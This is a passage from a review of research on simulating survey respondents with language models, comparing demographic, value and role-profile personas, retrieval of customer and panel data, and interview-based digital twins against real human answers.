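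When the personas came from a different survey and the model had to infer their demographics, they beat the baseline, a prompt with a single trait, in only one of 12 comparisons. The model had often assigned them to the wrong group. Using the participants' real demographics to assign them reduced the error in all 12 comparisons, but the baseline still did better in six. ValuesRAG has the same advantage of real demographics, because its collection includes them for everyone.

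Personas built from the same survey as the test questions did better. Lee and colleagues wrote each persona from part of a participant's answers to the General Social Survey and kept the remaining questions for the test. Personas built from at least 40% of the questions beat the baseline. With 80%, the average total variation distance was 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153 in three runs, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the baseline. The gain is consistent but small for so much human data. It was measured on whole groups, so it does not show that any persona answered like the person it was based on.

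*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* bases personas on people's values instead of their demographics. The researchers sampled participants from a country's World Values Survey data and turned their answers to the questions behind the survey's cultural map into short descriptions. Models then answered other questions as each of these people. For most combinations of model and country, the average answers were closer to the real ones than with demographic personas. The largest improvements were in countries such as Ghana, where the other prompts did badly. The descriptions also worked better than the raw survey answers.

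The simulated answers still varied too little. Raising the temperature would spread them out, but it would also pull the average towards the middle of the scale. The researchers therefore added a correction. If pₖ is the probability the model gives to option k and rₖ is that option's number, the corrected probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × exp(β rₖ),

where T controls the spread and β restores the original average. In the invented example below, T is 3 and β is about 0.19.

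| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 9% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 3.59 |
| After raising the temperature | 8% | 17% | 26% | 31% | 18% | 3.33 |
| After restoring the average | 5% | 13% | 24% | 34% | 24% | 3.59 |

The correction raises the standard deviation from 0.83 to 1.14 without changing the average. In the study, it brought the spread of simulated answers close to the human level on questions that the researchers had not used to choose T. However, they needed human answers to other questions to choose T. The added variety is also random, so a persona's answers may no longer be consistent with each other. The researchers would not have seen this, because they compared distributions one question at a time.

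Some later work searches for similar questions instead of similar people, as Meister and colleagues did. This solves a problem with ValuesRAG, which retrieves the same records whatever the question. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) includes a prompt like the one Meister and colleagues used among its baselines. It also reports the error of an even split between the options and the error of a second sample of real people. Both references would have made the ValuesRAG results easier to interpret.

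*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a successor to ValuesRAG, does not measure agreement with people. Its system embeds a user's profile and the subject of a request, then selects the most similar "cultural experts", which are language models prompted to represent particular cultures. The alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820, but this score is the share of selected experts whose culture the system itself has listed as relevant. The system could therefore get a perfect score without correctly predicting any person's answer.

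The content of the World Values Survey may also limit what retrieval can achieve. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected value questionnaires and responses to concrete situations from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. In the questionnaires, demographic groups within a culture differed almost as much as the cultures did (an average of 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures), which supports searching by more than nationality. But a person's questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For example, knowing that someone values tolerance or tradition in general does little to predict what they would tell a daughter who wants to move in with her boyfriend.

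## Retrieval from role profiles, customer records and news

ValuesRAG searches the survey answers of demographically similar people. Other systems search personality profiles, purchase histories, customers' posts, news or a person's own earlier answers. The choice of source limits what information a system can retrieve.

### Role profiles without human answers

The largest reported gain comes from a collection of role profiles that contains no human answers. *Synthesizing Public Opinions with LLMs* (Karanjai, Shor and colleagues, 2025) tested these profiles on 30 policy questions from the 2021 Cooperative Election Study. Shor, Kennedy and Austin used the same survey in their draft on partisan stereotypes.

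Each profile combines a political leaning (conservative, liberal or populist) with a trait from HEXACO, a personality model with six dimensions: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. The profile for a conscientious conservative, for example, describes a disciplined person who respects rules and wants efficient government. A language model expands these short descriptions into roles, which the system stores in a database. For each question, the system retrieves the best-matching part of a profile and tells the model to answer in that role.

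The table shows how often the models' answers agreed with people's. The comparison prompts included a few examples but no role profiles.

| | Prompt with examples | Role profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 73.1% | 84.1% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 71.6% | 77.9% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 70.2% | 73.3% |

The profiles removed about 40% of Llama's errors. But DeepSeek-R1 (32B), a model trained to reason before it answers, scored 79.8% without any profile, higher than either Gemma model with one. In the later draft by Shor and colleagues, predicting the majority answer for everyone matched about 57% of people's answers, so all of these results are probably well above that baseline.

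The profiles are stereotypes. The election study does not measure HEXACO traits, so the system has no data on whether a particular conservative is conscientious. In the published examples, the traits mostly follow political leaning, with liberals described as agreeable, open and emotional, and conservatives as the opposite. None of the examples describes a conservative who loves novelty. The personality traits therefore add little information about a person beyond their political leaning.

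Karanjai and colleagues suspect that the models had already learned which opinions go with which kinds of people, and that playing a role leads to "more opinionated" answers. That would explain the gain, but more opinionated answers can also match more individuals by exaggerating each group's majority view. Simulated Democrats and Republicans were already too far apart in nearly every model that Shor and colleagues tested. Karanjai and colleagues measured agreement, but not the spread of answers within parties or the gap between them.

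It changed the prompt's template as well as its content, so some of the gain may be due to the template rather than retrieval. Giving each simulated person a randomly chosen profile in the same template would have shown how much matching profiles to people mattered.

### Viewpoints from the model's own knowledge

CLAIMSIM, a second system without human answers, did much worse. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, built it to make a model consider several viewpoints before answering, hoping that conflicting opinions would stop the model from giving everybody the same answer. For each of a person's traits, such as sex, education or religion, the model writes five short opinions on the question. It then summarises where they agree and conflict, and uses the summaries to answer as the person.

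The test covered 100 participants in the World Values Survey and 16 questions about gender, politics and religion, using GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3 and Llama 4. For half of the questions, the models' opinions all expressed the same view, whatever the person's traits. For example, the models wrote only opinions in favour of governments having the right to keep people under video surveillance in public. They produced differing views on all the questions about religion and 60% of those about gender, but on only 15% of those about politics.

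Conflicting opinions did not necessarily help either. One man with a middle level of education, born in the 1970s, agreed that university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The opinions generated for men were that boys benefit more, while those for people with his level of education were that university is equally important for both. The model answered "disagree".

CLAIMSIM reduced the share of exact matches on the gender questions for all three models compared with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, from 40% to 30% for GPT-4o mini. On political questions, accuracy stayed the same for two models and fell for the third. The answers became more varied, but their distribution moved closer to people's in only five of the nine combinations of model and subject.

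Yu and colleagues attribute the fixed viewpoints to training on human ratings, though they tested no base models. Their result suggests that the role profiles succeeded partly because of the questions. American policy issues divide people along party lines that models have learned well, and each profile supplied one consistent political stance. CLAIMSIM instead had models combine contradictory opinions about people from all over the world. Neither method can correct a model that is wrong about a group, because the added text draws on the same knowledge that produced the error.

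### Valuations, incomes and products

*Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026), a Stanford working paper, uses language models to predict people's incomes and their willingness to accept (the smallest payment for which they would give up something, such as a digital service). Adding personal data beyond demographics significantly improved the predictions. Fine-tuning and retrieval improved them further, while changing the temperature or prompt style made little difference. Accuracy varied across goods and demographic groups.

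The paper's abstract does not give the size of these gains or the groups for which the predictions worked best. It is therefore evidence that personal data can help, but not that the predictions are good enough to replace a survey. Erik Brynjolfsson, José Ramón Enríquez and David Nguyen presented an earlier version in January 2025. They compared the models' predictions with data from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, and with valuations by more than 20,000 people, according to the conference programme, the American Economic Association's *Large Language Models and Generative AI* (2025).

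In *LLM Agents Predicting the Valuation of Goods*, Enriquez, Kazinnik and Nguyen (2024) registered a plan to give models richer data, namely a person's characteristics and that person's valuations of other goods. A woman who wants a large payment to give up one online service may want a large payment for others too, so her earlier valuations could show that she generally names high prices. Those valuations may be less useful for predicting that she would happily give up Facebook but not online maps. *Item-Mean Surrogates* found that, on other questions, a model recovered much more of a person's general tendency than of the exceptions to it.

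Fine-tuning on earlier surveys has a similar limit. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) estimated how much people would pay for products and their features. Fine-tuning on previous surveys made the estimates more accurate within the same product category, but not for new categories or for differences between customer segments. Those are the cases where a company would most want to avoid paying for a new survey.

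Retrieval can supply facts about products. *From RAGs to Riches*, a Marketing Science Institute research summary, describes digital twins fine-tuned on surveys and customer transactions, with retrieval adding knowledge of brands and products. According to the summary, the twins accurately predicted what consumers chose and how they rated it. The summary does not separate the effect of retrieval from that of fine-tuning. Product facts are the same for every customer, so any knowledge of how customers differ has to come from another source.

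### Film reviews and shopping histories

Many companies know what their customers bought or watched but not what they think about politics. In an October 2026 study, Lee and colleagues tested whether such records could help predict answers to opinion surveys. Besides the survey-based personas, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write personas from the film reviews of 1,079 people and the online purchases of 5,027. Claude also guessed each person's demographic traits, which determined the groups the persona could represent. For comparison, the researchers had Claude invent personas for each group without records.

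Three models then estimated how demographic groups had answered five surveys. The table shows the total variation distance between the estimates and the real answers, averaged here over the surveys.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 (70B) | Qwen 3 (32B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No description | 0.216 | 0.276 | 0.297 |
| One demographic trait | 0.197 | 0.255 | 0.279 |
| Invented personas | 0.206 | 0.250 | 0.270 |
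| Personas from film reviews | 0.212 | 0.285 | 0.284 |
| Personas from purchases | 0.206 | 0.264 | 0.267 |

With Claude, the single trait worked best, and film reviews were hardly better than no description. With Qwen, the purchase personas beat the single trait on all five surveys, so Lee and colleagues overstate how consistently their findings hold across models. But invented personas did almost as well as the purchase personas with Qwen, and better with Llama. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from having 30 different characters in each group rather than from the purchase records.

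The results were weak partly because Claude often guessed the demographics wrongly. The researchers could check this for personas based on three of the surveys, where they knew the participants' real traits. Only 40% to 55% of the guesses used to group the personas were right. For income, the figure was 25% to 35%, compared with 20% for picking one of the five income bands at random. Most of the personas in a "high-income" group could therefore describe people who did not have high incomes.

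Claude was more often right when it reported high confidence, and the researchers had already chosen the most confident guesses for each group. Real demographics usually helped more when the researchers used them only to sort the finished personas into groups. Giving Claude the demographics while it wrote the personas increased the error in seven of 12 comparisons and reduced it in four. Claude tended to begin these personas with a list of demographic facts and to say less about how the person thought.

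A persona in the right group can still be an unusual member of it. For each group, the team compared the 30 personas built from the General Social Survey with the group's real members on traits other than the one that defined the group. If the personas for women were much better educated than real women, for instance, that would count as a mismatch. Groups with larger mismatches tended to have larger errors, with a correlation of 0.63, or 0.32 using only rank order.

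Lee and colleagues argue that personas are useful even when they don't improve accuracy, because a researcher can look up the persona behind each answer and see how members of a group differ. But a persona can be easy to inspect and still poorly describe the person whose purchases it was based on.

### Customer posts, citations and refusals to answer

*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a research prototype from Adobe that lets designers interview simulated customers and makes the evidence behind each persona easier to inspect. The prototype searches the customer data at every turn of the conversation, whereas most such tools use the data once, to write the persona, and then generate answers without searching it again.

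The system starts with material in which customers talk about a brand, such as social media posts, images and video transcripts. It sorts this material into topics, derives personas from it and makes the posts searchable. When a designer asks a question, the system retrieves relevant posts and instructs the model to make only claims that the posts support. If it finds too little evidence, the persona says that the data do not cover the subject. After the conversation, a summary links each claim to the posts that support it.

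The designer can therefore check whether a customer really complained about the price of a subscription, for example. But the link does not show how common the complaint is. If 20% of customers were unhappy and were four times as likely to post as the others, they would write half of the posts, and a persona that accurately reflected all the posts would be far too negative about the brand. Experts who tried the system similarly said that it is hard to tell individual opinions from general patterns in online data.

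Designers can also use PersonaCite to show a persona a new feature or web page and ask for a reaction. Getting the system to refuse to answer is harder in this case, because nobody has posted about a feature that does not exist yet. The system must either decline or infer a reaction from posts about something similar, and the experts worried about such subtle inferences.

The evaluation consisted of feedback from 14 specialists in user research, product management, design and AI strategy, given in calls of 30 to 60 minutes during a three-month internal project. They valued the citations, the admissions of missing evidence and early tests of customers' reactions, and they asked for confidence scores. Truss did not check whether the personas' answers were correct or compare them with customers' answers, so the study shows what experts want from such a system but not whether retrieval made the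 personas more accurate.

Truss argues that hidden limits are more dangerous than inaccuracy, and proposes that every persona come with a card listing its sources, the number of users and messages behind it, and the subjects it covers. This is sensible for a design team that will talk to customers later. In a survey, though, a persona that refuses to answer leaves a gap in the data, and these gaps will be most common for people who post little. A refusal also differs from a person's "don't know", which is an answer that a simulation has to reproduce.

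### Voter records, attitudes and live news

The polling company Verasight has tried to reproduce such answers along with the rest of a survey. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it would benefit commercially if simulated surveys failed, but it publishes its prompts and question wording, which makes its tests easier to check.

Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, simulated 1,500 members of Verasight's panel. The original prompts described each person's demographics, ideology and party. Three new versions added whether the person had voted in the 2024 primaries and general election, and one also included their opinion of Donald Trump's tariffs. The team also asked the model to reason step by step and replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in two of them.

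The version with the most information came within one percentage point of the real survey when predicting which party people would vote for in the 2026 congressional elections. But it was the least accurate of the four on Trump's approval rating, where all three new versions did worse than the original. On whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a way to gain legal status, the error reached 11.3 points. According to Morris and colleagues, adding attitudes made the model match individual people better but did not improve the totals, perhaps because it misclassified undecided people. Better evidence about individuals can therefore make a poll less accurate if the remaining errors are all in the same direction.

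The company built a more elaborate system called THESEUS for *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026). It draws 1,000 people from US census records, which contain no political information. Statistical models trained on about 15,000 survey participants then assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote, a view of their personal finances and a main source of news. GPT-5.4 uses each profile to estimate the probability of each answer to 16 questions.

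The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied greatly between questions.

| Question | Average error |
|---|---|
| Vote for Congress | 1.8 points |
| Trump's approval rating | 2.1 points |
| High-skilled immigration | 4.1 points |
| New tariffs | 5.3 points |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 points |
| Tax cuts or social spending | 11.0 points |
| Awareness of the US strike on Venezuela | 12.8 points |

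The first two errors are close to those expected from a real poll of 1,000 people. Party and past votes predict these answers very well, and pollsters ask the questions so often that a simulation is hardly needed. Party membership is a much weaker predictor of whether someone has been following events in Venezuela, which took place after the model was trained.

Morris and colleagues tested current news, which should be most useful for questions like that one. They added it to the prompts together with an estimate of how the whole country would answer, and the results got worse on most questions. The simulated people's answers moved towards the national estimate, as if the added text were an instruction, and became less varied. The report gives no figures for this test, and the effects of the news and the estimate can't be separated because both were added at once.

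The national estimate worked better when the team applied it after the model had answered. They shifted everyone's probabilities by the same amount on the logit scale, where a probability p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)), until the simulated average was halfway to the estimate. Suppose two simulated people have a 20% and an 80% chance of supporting a policy, and the national estimate is 70%. Their average is 50%, so the target is 60%, and the shift gives them probabilities of 32% and 88%. If both had copied the estimate, each would have a 70% chance and the difference between them would be lost. However, the estimate came from a language model, so the method depends on that model being right about the country.

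The errors within parties were larger than the overall ones, at 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. The simulated partisans were too close to an even split, whereas those in most other studies were exaggerated. This may be because THESEUS uses separate statistical models to predict party and past vote from demographics and location. In a group of similar people who are evenly divided between the parties, about half of the simulated Democrats could be assigned a past vote for Trump, though few real Democrats voted for him. Such contradictory profiles would pull the language model's answers towards the middle.

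Step-by-step reasoning helped THESEUS more than any other change, reducing the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points, although it had brought no measurable benefit in 2025. The later prompt was much more specific. It told the model which traits to consider and in what order, and that 18% to 35% of people answer "don't know" to questions about obscure policies. An earlier version had given almost no such answers to a question about housing. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the pollsters' knowledge of how people answer surveys rather than from better reasoning.

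### Earlier answers from the same person

None of these tests compares different sources on the same people and questions. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. The study used the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households, and predicted answers from 2023 onwards using only what the participants had said before then. In the main results, the earlier answers came from one-off surveys and the new questions from the panel's regular questionnaires, so the model could not look up a person's previous answer to the same question.

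The study simulated 500 people with three models, adding more evidence at each step. The first prompt contained no information about the person, and the second gave 34 background facts such as age, income and household. The third added a written summary of the person's earlier answers. The last two prompts added some of the original answers, which the system chose for their similarity to the new questions, either by shared words or by embeddings. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4. The last column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the simulated and human distributions are the same.

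| Information about the person | Exact matches | Distance between distributions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| Background facts | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and summary | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| Background, summary and answers with shared words | 52.9% | 0.315 |
| Background, summary and answers with similar embeddings | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Retrieving a person's own answers increased matches for all three models, but only by about one percentage point. The two kinds of search did about equally well, so a more sophisticated search is unlikely to make much difference. The distributions improved more clearly, mostly because of the background facts. Jia and colleagues did not report how often guessing the most common human answer would have been right. That guess has beaten language models in other studies, so 53% may not be an improvement on it.

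Matching the distributions did not reproduce the relations between people's answers either. When the researchers sorted real and simulated people into clusters by their answers, the two sets of clusters had almost nothing in common for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Predictions were least accurate on questions that divided people and for respondents with unusual answers, where evidence about the individual would be most useful.

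These results suggest that retrieval works better with sources that differ from one simulated person to the next, belong to the right person or group, and cover subjects close to the question. The live news did not vary between simulated people, and the misassigned personas belonged to the wrong person or group. The evidence is most direct for relevance to the question. Lee and colleagues got their clearest gains from answers to the same survey, and the Dutch panel members' related answers still helped when added to a summary of everything they had said.

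It is less clear whether the evidence has to come from real people. Stock profiles produced the largest gain in accuracy, and invented personas did about as well as personas based on purchases. But the role-profile experiment measured only agreement, and it used questions where political party strongly predicts the answer. No experiment has yet compared a person's own answers, a stranger's answers and an invented profile of equal length in the same model, measuring both how accurate the model's answers are and how much members of the same group disagree.

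## Interviews: giving the model evidence about one person

Retrieving Dutch panel members' earlier answers increased exact matches by only about one percentage point. A long interview might help more, because people can explain themselves and mention things that no questionnaire asks about. The best-known evidence that it does is from Park, Zou and colleagues' *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They first ran the simulations with GPT-4o and reran them in 2026 with Claude Opus 5.5. Two other teams gave models hours of survey answers or an hour-long interview and found little or no benefit.

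### Two hours with an AI interviewer

In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults each talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours. The 99 scripted questions came from the American Voices Project, a study in which people across the United States describe their lives. The first question was about the person's life story, and later ones covered family, work, health, money, the police, religion and politics. The interviewer used GPT-4o to determine when to add follow-up questions, and added about 82 per interview. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

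A survey company recruited the participants with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Only 2% had not finished high school (the target was 11%), and 35% were Democrats (the target was 27%). After the interview, participants answered the core questions of the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

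To simulate a participant, Park and colleagues put the whole transcript into the prompt with up to four questions at a time, so the system did not have to search for relevant passages. Some interview questions were almost the same as survey questions, such as whether the person owns or rents their home. The team compared every survey question with every interview question and removed 27 of the 177 survey questions from the scoring, which lowered the accuracy of the interview-based simulations from 72.4% to 69.4%.

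### Accuracy relative to a person's own consistency

People do not always agree with themselves. On the remaining 150 questions, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers two weeks later. Retest-normalised accuracy divides a simulation's accuracy by this consistency:

69.4 / 79.5 = 0.87.

The published value is 0.88, probably because the team calculated the ratio for each person before averaging. With GPT-4o it was 0.83.

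Even a constant guess does well on this measure, so the last column of the table shows how far each simulation gets from the constant guess (0%) to the participants' own consistency (100%).

| Information in the prompt | Correct answers | Divided by consistency | Progress from constant guess to consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone (no model) | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Age, gender, race, ideology and party | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
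| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Participants two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

The interview clearly helped, since demographics alone hardly improved on the constant guess. But even with the interview, the simulation got only halfway from the constant guess to the participants' own consistency, which is hard to see from the figure of 0.87.

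Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 90% of the time, independently each time. Two of their answers agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a program that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.90 / 0.82 ≈ 1.10. People may also remember their first answers, which would raise their consistency and lower the normalised score. The measure is still useful because it shows which errors no simulation could be expected to avoid.

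### Facts, self-descriptions and opinions

Claude Opus 5.5 read the interview transcripts of 200 participants and judged whether each survey answer was stated or could be inferred with reasonable confidence. For example, one participant said they had been "on disability for about 17 years", which implies that they have no supervisor at work. Participants stated 10.5% of the answers in their interviews and either stated or implied 41.4%. The table groups the survey questions by subject and adds the personality questionnaire items. The last three columns show the percentage of answers that match the participants' original ones.

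| Subject | Stated in the interview | Stated or implied | Demographics only | Interview | Participants two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% | 65% | 80% | 85% |
| Self-descriptions, such as health and class | 16% | 72% | 45% | 66% | 76% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% | 62% | 67% | 78% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% | 61% | 65% | 79% |
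| Personality items | 3% | 53% | 35% | 40% | 57% |

The interview raised accuracy by 15 to 21 points on facts and self-descriptions, but by only 4 to 5 points on attitudes. A researcher simulating an opinion poll can therefore expect much less than the overall gain of 9 points. A person's other survey answers were more useful for attitudes, and combining them with the interview raised accuracy to 71% on political questions and 69% on social and moral ones.

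The model did more than look up answers, since the simulation was still 5 points more accurate than one based on demographics when the interview neither stated nor clearly implied an answer. In an exploratory test, randomly removing 80% of the transcript reduced accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary of the facts reduced it to 68.7%.

The personality results depend heavily on the type of correlation. For each participant, the team correlated the five simulated trait scores with the five real ones. The average was 0.73 with demographics, 0.83 with the interview and 0.95 for the participants' own retest. But a simulation can score higher on this measure by matching the general pattern of which traits people rate highest. The correlation across people, which measures how well the simulation captures differences between them in traits such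 as extraversion, was 0.56 for the interview-based simulation and 0.86 for the retest.

### Groups and the range of opinion

Interviews might also help with groups that models usually predict badly. Park and colleagues compared accuracy for the best- and worst-predicted groups. The gap between ideological groups was 7.9 percentage points with demographics, 6.9 with the interview and 5.2 with both interview and survey answers. Only the improvement with both was significant. The gap between levels of education fell from 6.9 points to 4.0 with the interview and 2.7 with both. However, the gap between racial groups grew from 1.8 points to 3.6 with the interview.

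Some of these gaps would exist even in a very good simulation, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Participants' own consistency differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups and 3.7 points between racial groups. The racial gap may therefore be larger with interviews because the simulation had become accurate enough for differences in consistency to matter.

The interviews also made the simulated population more varied and its opinions less uniform.

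| | Demographics | Interview | Interview and survey answers | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Average correlation between answers | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Variance on the first principal component | 43% | 28% | 24% | 14% |
| Average correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Even with both kinds of evidence, the answers were too similar and too ideological. Much of the lost spread would again occur with any good predictor, since a conventional supervised predictor had a relative standard deviation of 0.85. But the supervised predictor exaggerated the correlations between answers by a factor of 1.45, compared with 1.74 for the language model with the combined prompt. The additional exaggeration probably comes from the language model itself.

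### Games for real money

The interviews did not help predict how people behaved in the economic games. In one game, participants divided $5 between themselves and a stranger. In others, they decided how much money to entrust to another player, how much to return when another player entrusted money to them, how much to pay into a common pot, and whether to cooperate with a partner who might not.

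On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.28 with the interview and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own retest gave 0.21. Within each game, the interview-based simulation predicted who was generous slightly better than the demographic one, but its correlation across people was only 0.11, compared with 0.04 for demographics and 0.44 for the retest.

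No transcript stated how the person would play, and Claude found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. The simulated players largely kept to the model's default behaviour. On average, participants in the trust game sent the other player 68% of their money. The model sent 50% with no information about the person and 51% with the interview.

### Twins that answered 500 questions

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gave its models even more evidence, but from questionnaires. It used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The questions took 145 minutes on average, over four sessions. More than half measured personality, and the rest covered demographics, cognitive ability, economic preferences, prices, and well-known experiments on biases in judgement. *Item-Mean Surrogates* used the same dataset.

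In an earlier test on questions held back from the dataset, the twins' accuracy was 88% of the participants' own consistency. That test had no demographic baseline. Peng and colleagues added one and invited participants back for 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, privacy, luxury goods and sharing misinformation. In total, 1,784 took part. GPT-4.1 answered the same questions as each person, with all of that person's earlier answers in the prompt.

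The team scored the twins on 164 outcomes in two ways. Accuracy was 1 minus the average difference between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person chooses 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chooses 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6 = 0.83. Correlation measured whether people who gave higher answers than other people had twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

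| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers (no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The hundreds of extra answers did not significantly improve accuracy over demographics alone. They did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still low. Other settings and models made little difference, and the best version reached 0.23. A summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers did about equally well.

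The correlation can improve without the accuracy improving, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall level of the answers. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Twins that answer 3 and 5 put the two people in the right order, but each is off by one point, just as they would be if both answered 3.

The accuracy measure also leaves little room for improvement. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, always choosing the midpoint would score 0.75. The small difference between 0.746 and 0.748 is therefore weaker evidence against the twins than their low correlation is.

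The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were also closer to the answers of a model that knew nothing about the person (an average distance of 0.175) than to the person's own (0.252). This comparison is somewhat unfair, because people's answers contain random variation that no prediction can match. But when Park and colleagues ran a similar test on their own simulations, those given both interviews and survey answers matched the person 73% of the time and the uninformed model 64% of the time. Simulations based on demographics matched the person 61% of the time and the uninformed model 75% of the time.

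Peng and colleagues also found that the twins trusted people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring by algorithm more readily and answered factual questions with unrealistic, almost perfect accuracy. In a new experiment, the twins did not show the default effect, which is people's tendency to stick with a preselected option. They showed it strongly in a classic published experiment, probably because the model's training data described the result. Tests based on famous studies can therefore make simulated people look more realistic than they are.

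### An hour of interview and 25 dilemmas

The twins might have failed because answers to questionnaires are a poor substitute for conversation. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested conversation directly. 46 adults typed answers to a language model for about an hour. The model asked ten questions about areas such as fears and relationships, then three to five follow-ups based on the answers. The participants then responded to 25 everyday dilemmas with no correct answer, many based on classic problems in moral psychology, and GPT-5 tried to predict their choices.

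| Information about the person | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.392 |
| Ten main answers | 0.395 |
| Full transcript | 0.400 |
| Interviewer's summary | 0.388 |
| Most common answer among the other participants (no model) | 0.407 |

None of the differences was significant. For 26 participants, Su and colleagues also compared the tailored follow-ups with four fixed questions. Accuracy was 0.402 with the tailored questions and 0.394 with the fixed ones, so tailoring the questions made no clear difference.

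The transcripts did contain information about personality. Participants had reported their Myers-Briggs type, one of 16 categories in a popular personality test, and could name two types if unsure. When GPT-5 had two guesses, adding the follow-ups to the ten main answers raised its success rate from 0.326 to 0.543. On the Big Five traits, which are far more widely used in research, the rate of correct high-or-low predictions rose only from 0.604 to 0.617. The team concludes that interviews reveal traits but not how people decide. The evidence for the claim about traits is weaker, because the larger gain came from one coarse measure and a small sample.

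### Missing evidence and unused evidence

A model may predict a person's choice wrongly because the transcript lacks the evidence needed to tell that choice from the others, or because the model fails to use evidence that is there. Better search or a better model can help only if the transcript contains the evidence. If it doesn't, someone has to ask the person different questions.

To find out which was more common, Su and colleagues audited all 453 wrong predictions that GPT-5 made from the full transcripts on the 17 multiple-choice dilemmas. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the transcript, the person's choice, and GPT-5's prediction with its stated reasons. Claude first looked for a passage that would lead a careful reader to favour one option. If it found one, it checked whether GPT-5 had cited that passage, then whether the error came from failing to combine several passages or from drawing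 the wrong conclusion from a single one.

| Cause of the error | Errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No distinguishing evidence in the transcript | 385 | 85.0% |
| Model overlooked the evidence | 17 | 3.8% |
| Model failed to combine evidence from several passages | 20 | 4.4% |
| Model drew the wrong conclusion | 31 | 6.8% |

These figures put a limit on what better retrieval could achieve. The 46 participants each faced 17 such dilemmas, 782 in total, and GPT-5 got 42.1% right. Correcting all 17 errors in which it overlooked evidence would raise its accuracy to 44.2%, and correcting every error in which it had evidence and failed to use it would raise it to 50.8%.

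In 60% of the cases without distinguishing evidence, the transcript contained something related, such as a general wish to avoid conflict. Dispositions like this often fit several options at once. For example, a person who wants to avoid conflict might still confront a friend who owes them money.

Claude found distinguishing evidence for 63% of the correct predictions it checked and 15% of the wrong ones, but knowing the outcomes may have led it to see evidence it otherwise would not have seen. The team therefore had it reread the transcripts without seeing any choices or predictions. This time it found relevant evidence for 52% of the 782 dilemmas, but an explicit statement about that kind of situation for only nine. Where it found evidence, the option it considered best supported matched the person's real choice 35% of the time, while the most common answer among the other participants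 matched it 48% of the time.

This second audit is more convincing because hindsight cannot affect it. Repeating both audits with a second language model, from OpenAI, gave similar results, though no human checked the labels. The study also didn't retest people, so some of the missing evidence may never have existed. If people would choose differently a week later, no interview could reveal a stable reason for their choice.

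In other studies, models clearly left evidence unused. Wang, Shan and Ku fitted a regression to Pew data, and it found far more group differences than the language models did when given the same profiles and earlier answers. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on other participants' answers, its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 75.2% with the same interviews and survey answers in the prompt. Fine-tuning on demographics alone gave only 62.2%, so the model had mostly learned to make better use of the evidence about each person.

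### Measures, length and sample size

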